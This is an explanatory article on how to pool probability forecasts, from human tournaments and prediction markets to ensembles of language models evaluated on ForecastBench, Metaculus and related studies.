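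Researchers avoid infinite log-odds by replacing 0% with a small positive number, and three analyses of the project's data used 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The choice can matter a great deal in a small group. If four people say 20% and one says 0%, the logarithmic pool gives 12%, 8% or 5%, depending on the replacement. The linear pool gives 16%.

Pooling is also difficult when only one forecaster has inside information. Suppose a government official puts the chance of an unusual new policy at 90%, and five outsiders put it at 1%. The linear pool gives 16%, and the logarithmic pool gives only 3%. If the outsiders know nothing beyond a 1% prior, the right answer is 90%. Averaging log-odds preserves strong evidence when the other forecasts are near 50%, but here each outsider's 1% also counts as strong evidence, so the average counts the same prior five times.

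Part of the disagreement is about what to average. Suppose one forecaster thinks an institution has a 20% risk of collapsing every year and another thinks the risk is 1%. If we average these to a 10.5% annual risk, the institution has an 11% chance of surviving for 20 years. But the forecasters' separate estimates imply 20-year survival chances of about 1% and 82%, which average 41%. The second calculation is right for someone who thinks one of the forecasters is correct, because each year of survival is evidence for the lower risk. An aggregator should therefore combine forecasts of the event that matters to the decision rather than forecasts of one step towards it.

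### Polls and prediction markets

In a *prediction market*, forecasters combine their own forecasts by trading a contract that pays, say, $1 if the event happens, so a price of 60 cents corresponds to a forecast of 60%. In theory, anyone who knows something the price does not reflect can profit by trading on it, which moves the price in the right direction. Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, told Penn Today that in theory markets should "always win" (*Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*).

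*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, compared prediction markets with polls that asked people for probabilities. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to one method or the other and compared the results on 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But polls of teams were more accurate than the markets once the researchers gave more weight to forecasters with better records, favoured recent forecasts and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

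The winner therefore depended on the combination rule. Satopää and colleagues found that markets were better at combining scattered information than any statistical rule they tested, while the statistical rules were slightly better at removing bias and noise. Market prices still left out some of what traders knew. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019), Dana, Atanasov and colleagues asked traders to state a probability before each order. Combining these probabilities with the prices gave significantly more accurate forecasts than the prices alone.

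The choice of rule also complicates a popular claim that the project's forecasters were about 30% more accurate than professional intelligence analysts. The analysts' forecasts came from prices on their internal market, while the project's came from polls combined with a logit rule. The project's market differed little in accuracy from the analysts' market. Some of the 30% therefore probably comes from how the forecasts were combined, and the comparison cannot show how accurate the analysts would have been with the logit rule.

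### Forecasters who do not fit the theory

Most of the theorems assume calibrated experts, but the tournament scores show that many participants were not calibrated. If 19% of events happen, someone who always forecasts 19% has an expected Brier score of 0.19 × 0.81, or about 0.15. A calibrated forecaster can never have a higher (worse) expected score than this, because evidence can only improve her expected score. Untrained individuals scored 0.21 a month before the outcome, and trained individuals scored 0.19.

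Mellers and colleagues nevertheless described the project's forecasters as well calibrated overall, though somewhat overconfident. The researchers measured how often the outcome a forecaster thought more likely came true. By that measure, a forecaster can be right 80% of the time when 80% confident and still be wrong far more often when predicting change than when predicting the status quo. The theorems require a stricter kind of calibration, in which changes given an 80% probability happen 80% of the time.

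The assumption of a shared, known prior is also doubtful. The project did not routinely ask people for their beliefs before they looked at the evidence, so researchers had to supply a prior. For their rule based on the partial-information model, Satopää and colleagues tried both 50% and the average forecast on a question's third day as the prior and got very similar results. They recommend that forecasters first agree on a base rate and then adjust it for the evidence in each case. This would give an aggregator something close to the prior that Bordley's formula and the extremizing theorems require.

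The average has the same proven advantage over a randomly chosen forecaster whether forecasts differ because of evidence or error, which is why simple averaging worked so well on such a noisy crowd. The proof that averages are underconfident, however, requires calibrated forecasts, so it cannot by itself explain why extremizing helped in the tournament.

Satopää and colleagues suspect that even the superforecasters sometimes did not report their true beliefs. In roughly the last ten days before an outcome, their forecasts became too extreme, and their bias was briefly larger than that of ordinary teams. Under a proper scoring rule, honesty is the best strategy for a forecaster who wants the best expected score, but not necessarily for one who wants to come first on a leader board. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 5% chance. Reporting 0.5% instead worsens her expected Brier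 score only from 0.0475 to 0.0495, and it gives her a slightly better score than honesty 95% of the time. She may accept that gamble if she cares only about finishing first, and an aggregator who then extremizes her forecast makes the error worse.

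## Combining the forecasts of language models

Language models allow a more direct test of combination rules than most human panels, because many models can answer the same questions on the same day and their record grows with every round. The main source of such data is ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. As Epoch AI explains, ForecastBench asks about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so a model cannot have memorized the answers. Some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the rest from databases on topics such as share prices and armed conflicts.

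### How correlated errors limit an average

Suppose n forecasts are unbiased and equally good. Each has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average's error is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by n²:

error variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding more forecasts shrinks only the second term, so the error variance never falls below ρσ². The table shows how much of a single forecast's error variance remains, as a share.

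| Correlation of errors | 3 forecasts | 10 forecasts | Unlimited forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 47% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.77 | 85% | 79% | 77% |

The last row uses a measured figure from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Some models may have learned outcomes during training, but the mean was 0.78 after removing the questions where this seemed most likely. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people and concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

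That conclusion is too strong, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If three forecasters correctly give a coin toss 50%, they still all miss by 50 points in the same direction. Even if each forecast differs from 50% by an independent amount of about 10 points, the errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or 0.96.

However, chance cannot explain all of the overlap. On the questions left after the check for memorized outcomes, the models had Brier scores of 0.21 to 0.25, while the Metaculus community scored 0.10. The average forecast of even an unlimited number of such models would score about 0.18, according to the formula. Part of the gap may come from news, since the models saw only the question and its background. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, and averaging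 cannot remove a bias that every forecaster shares.

### Choosing models that differ

Another way to measure overlap is to compare the forecasts with each other, without using the outcomes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) did this for five models on 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The forecasts of GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were close to those of Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 and a smaller model that the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more from Gemini.

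The researchers then looked for the best average of five forecasts, with at most three from any one model. Of the 101 possible combinations, the best used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. They scored the combinations on a logarithmic scale where a forecast of 50% earns 0 points and a perfect forecast earns 100. Grok 4 was only third best alone, but the best combination without it scored 1.7 points less. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because other models could easily replace either one. Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the combinations on the same 113 questions and give no confidence intervals, so these differences are rough.

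A model can also differ from the others because it is worse. In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) grouped 25 models by the similarity of their written reasoning on 350 unrelated problems, then took the most typical model from each of three groups. On two benchmarks, these three models predicted future events better than a vote of all 25, at about a fifth of the cost. Choosing the most dissimilar models did not reliably help.

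### Pairs of weaker models

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, the largest test of combination rules on language models, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined whether two weaker models can together match a stronger one. They took forecasts from 30 rounds of ForecastBench between July 2024 and June 2026. They picked one version from each family of models and formed 16 overlapping groups, with 70 forecasters in all. Each group had 7 to 18 members that had all answered at least 1,000 of the same yes-or-no questions.

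The researchers split each group's questions at random into a training half and a test half. The model with the best Brier score on the test half became the group's benchmark. They then combined every pair of the other models, which gave 1,121 pairs across the groups.

They tested two rules with weights learned from the training half. The learned linear rule is

p* = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

with any result above 1 cut back to 1. The learned log-odds rule adds the two log-odds in the same way. The weights cannot be negative, but unlike those of ordinary pools, they need not add up to 1. The table compares these rules with simple averages and with the rules that have the best worst-case guarantees for two experts.

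| Rule | Groups in which some pair matched or beat the best model | Pairs that did so | Pairs within 5% of the best model's score or better | Pairs at least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Learned log-odds | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |
| Simple average | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
| Equally weighted logarithmic pool | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |
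| Precision-weighted | 10 of 16 | 4.3% | 32.3% | 58.7% |
| Log-odds rule with α = 0.56 | 9 of 16 | 3.9% | 31.3% | 54.0% |
| Average-prior | 5 of 16 | 3.6% | 30.0% | 53.5% |
| Adjusted average-prior | 6 of 16 | 3.2% | 29.1% | 55.5% |

Learning the weights improved on the simple average for 85% of the pairs, whereas in economics equal weights are usually hard to beat. One reason for the difference is that each pair had at least 500 training questions to fit only two weights. Another is that the learned rule is not limited to what a weighted average can do.

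In nine of the 16 groups, the fitted weights of the best linear pair add up to between 0.66 and 0.80, so the rule lowers every forecast by a fifth to a third. In one of these groups, the best pair gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a weight of 0.45 and Mistral Large 0.23, so if both models forecast 60%, the rule returns 41%. This corrects for models that give "yes" too high a probability, as Spiro's did. The five groups in which pairs improved most on the best single model are all among these nine.

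The learned log-odds rule cannot make this correction. It leaves two forecasts of 50% at 50% whatever the weights, and it can only move other forecasts towards or away from that point. In the group with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, 27 of the 28 pairs matched or beat the best model under the linear rule, but only two did so under the log-odds rule.

Peng and colleagues checked whether recalibration alone could explain the gains. They adjusted each weaker model's forecasts with a slope and a constant in log-odds, fitted on the training half. The best adjusted model matched or beat the benchmark in seven groups, compared with 11 for the best pair, and did as well as the best pair in only two. Combining two models therefore seems to add something beyond recalibration, but the comparison favours the pairs. A group of 18 models has 136 pairs to choose from and only 17 weaker models. They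 also left the benchmark unadjusted, and it might have beaten many of the pairs if they had recalibrated it too.

Larger teams helped little. With the learned linear rule, some team of three matched or beat the best model in 12 of the 16 groups, and some team of four or five did so in 11. When the researchers allowed only pairs that together cost less than the best model, a pair matched or beat it in just two groups.

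### How the worst-case rules performed

The simple average matched the best model more often than any of the four worst-case rules did. This was also true in nine groups with at least 4,000 shared questions, where the simple average matched the best model for 12% of pairs, the worst-case rules for 3% to 6%, and the learned linear rule for 67%. These figures are hard to attribute to a bias in favour of new rules, because Peng's team includes all three researchers who proposed the log-odds rule.

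The fixed rules often give almost the same answer. For forecasts of 30% and 60%, the simple average is 45%, and the logarithmic pool and all four worst-case rules give between 44% and 45%. The learned linear rule gives 27% with the weights for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large. If the models overestimate the chance of "yes" by many points, the choice among the fixed rules hardly matters, much as in Kong and colleagues' experiment with people.

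These results don't contradict the worst-case theorems, which assume calibrated experts whose evidence is conditionally independent or Blackwell-ordered. Models that share training data and a bias towards "yes" don't fit those assumptions. A rule with the best worst-case guarantee can also do slightly worse than another on typical questions. But the test does show that the guarantees are a poor guide to choosing a rule for these models when past outcomes are available.

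### What the test data decided

The result of 11 groups out of 16 overstates what a user could achieve. A group counts as a success if any of its pairs matched the best model on the test half, and nobody could have known beforehand which pair that would be. The 28.1% is more useful because it is the chance that a pair chosen at random from the weaker models succeeds.

Peng and colleagues also used the test half to choose the benchmark, which biases the comparison against the pairs. Luck probably contributed to the best test score, which makes that model harder to beat. A user who picked the strongest model on the training half would sometimes get one with a worse test score.

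The random split could also put related questions in different halves, so the training half could contain information about outcomes in the test half. Some ForecastBench questions, for example, combine two events, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or only in the first. The split mixes early and late questions too, whereas a real aggregator has to learn from the past alone. The 16 groups are not independent tests, because they share many models (GPT-4.1 is in 11 of them).

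### Learning weights from a few old questions

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) fitted two learned rules to 160 questions that had resolved before September 2025 on the prediction market Manifold. He then tested the rules on 94 later questions, whose outcomes none of his 15 models could have seen in training. The models could not search for news.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
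| Always saying 50% | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Simple average | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

Both learned rules beat every individual model and every simple rule, but only logistic regression beat a constant forecast of 50%, and only narrowly. Its score is 0.072 better than the simple average's, and always forecasting 50% would have achieved 0.063 of that improvement. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme. Douven also found a formula that uses only two models, Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku, and scores 0.243. It applies the logistic function to the difference between their forecasts, so its result always lies between 27% and 73%.

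Douven gives more credit to the models' different errors. The regression put larger weights on models whose errors were less like the others', and the weights were almost unrelated to accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative. Dawid and colleagues' theory allows for negative weights, because a weak forecaster can reveal an error that a stronger one also makes. But some of the negative weights may be due to chance, since the regression estimated 15 weights from 160 training questions.

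Some models had also already learned the answers to the training questions. On Douven's first set of 208 mostly older questions, the average of ten large commercial models had a Brier score of 0.254, and that of five small models had 0.345. On the 94 later questions, the scores were 0.312 and 0.340. An aggregator who learns weights from old questions may therefore give models more weight for memorized answers, which don't help with new questions.

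### Averaging repeated runs of one system

An aggregator with only one good model can run it several times, since its searches and answers vary from run to run. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which each run searches the news independently and produces a probability. On 498 questions from the original ForecastBench, the researchers compared several ways of using ten runs.

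| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Average of ten runs, then extremized | 0.1076 |
| Median of the superforecasters | 0.1110 |

Averaging the runs lowered the score by less than 4%. The formula for correlated errors gives a correlation of about 0.96 between runs, partly because they share outcomes. Averaging an unlimited number of runs would lower the score only to about 0.1135.

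Extremizing helped more than averaging did. Alur and colleagues multiplied the average's log-odds by √3, or about 1.73, which turns 70% into 81%. They took the number from Neyman and Roughgarden's guarantee for large panels, which applies to moving an average of probabilities away from a known prior when the experts have partly separate evidence. The guarantee doesn't cover this use, because Alur and colleagues moved log-odds away from 50% and their ten forecasts came from the same system.

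A better explanation for the gain is that the models' forecasts are too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues report that models often give 60% when something like 85% is justified, and they suspect that training on human ratings is the cause. Averaging the probabilities from classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, can also give results too far from 0% and 100%. This happens because errors near the ends of the scale pull an average towards 50%, as Baron and colleagues noted for people.

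Not all models need extremizing. In Peng and colleagues' nine groups with at least 4,000 shared questions, the log-odds weights of the best pairs add up to between 0.65 and 0.85, which moves the ordinary logarithmic pool towards 50%. The right correction depends on the models and the questions, so fitting it to recent outcomes is safer than taking it from a theorem.

Alur and colleagues also gave the ten forecasts to another language model. When this supervisor read only the forecasts and their reasoning before giving its own probability, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. When it could search for facts to settle disagreements, it scored 0.1125. Searching gave it new evidence, which no function of the ten forecasts can use.

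Combining a forecast with a less accurate one can improve it. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from prediction markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111, where lower is better. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106.

### When the best model wins alone

Combining forecasts does not always help. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked models to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Fundraising was still under way, so nobody knew the results. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, and its 870 answers gave a complete ranking.

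The ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking. The human evaluators, who included managers and trained investors, had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45. Neither crowds of models nor teams of people and models did better than Gemini alone. Adding weaker forecasts can dilute the best one, as in Qian and colleagues' example of a forecaster who already uses nearly all the available information. But the researchers identified the best model only after seeing the results, and 30 projects are too few to distinguish between models of similar skill.

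### Language models and the best human forecasters

Language models have improved quickly as forecasters. When Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced their benchmark in *ForecastBench* (2024), expert forecasters were more accurate than the best model. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The top system came from Cassi AI, and the others included models from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system is an ensemble, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by Lightning Rod, which has a competing system.

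The benchmark compares forecasters who did not all answer the same questions. Lightning Rod notes that the human panel last gave forecasts in 2024, on a different set of questions from the newest systems. The human result also comes from a combined forecast, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that comparing a single model with the median of a crowd was unfair. The AIA Forecaster's comparison used crowds on both sides, with ten runs of the system against an average of eight superforecasters per question.

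Market questions raise a further difficulty, because ForecastBench shows some systems the current market price. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that these systems may mostly be copying the price. Its *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Earlier in 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* put the Brier score on market questions at about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that as of August 11, 2026, none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had improved on the market price by more than chance could explain. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

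Many claims that AI has matched superforecasters also rely on questions that had already resolved, as *AI forecasting in 2026* points out. The AIA Forecaster's main result does too. Its developers estimated that about 1.65% of its search results contained information from after the forecast date, and that this had almost no effect on its score. They also tested it on live markets, where it scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111, but only 64 questions had resolved, too few to show a real difference.

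Metaculus runs a contest in which AI forecasters (bots) and people answer the same new questions. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The contest compares a team of the professionals with a team of the ten best bots, and a score of zero means the teams are equal. The bot team was 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points behind in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a gap of 0.26 points in the summer round, far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

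Bots have also done well against a wider field. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, 2026, they held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus contest that had not yet finished. De Neufville works with a company that enters such contests.

The summer results also show how much the choice of forecasters matters. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, while the team of ten nearly matched them. Metaculus chose the top ten in the spring round by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer. That selection used only information that an aggregator could have had, unlike the choice of the best pairs on ForecastBench.
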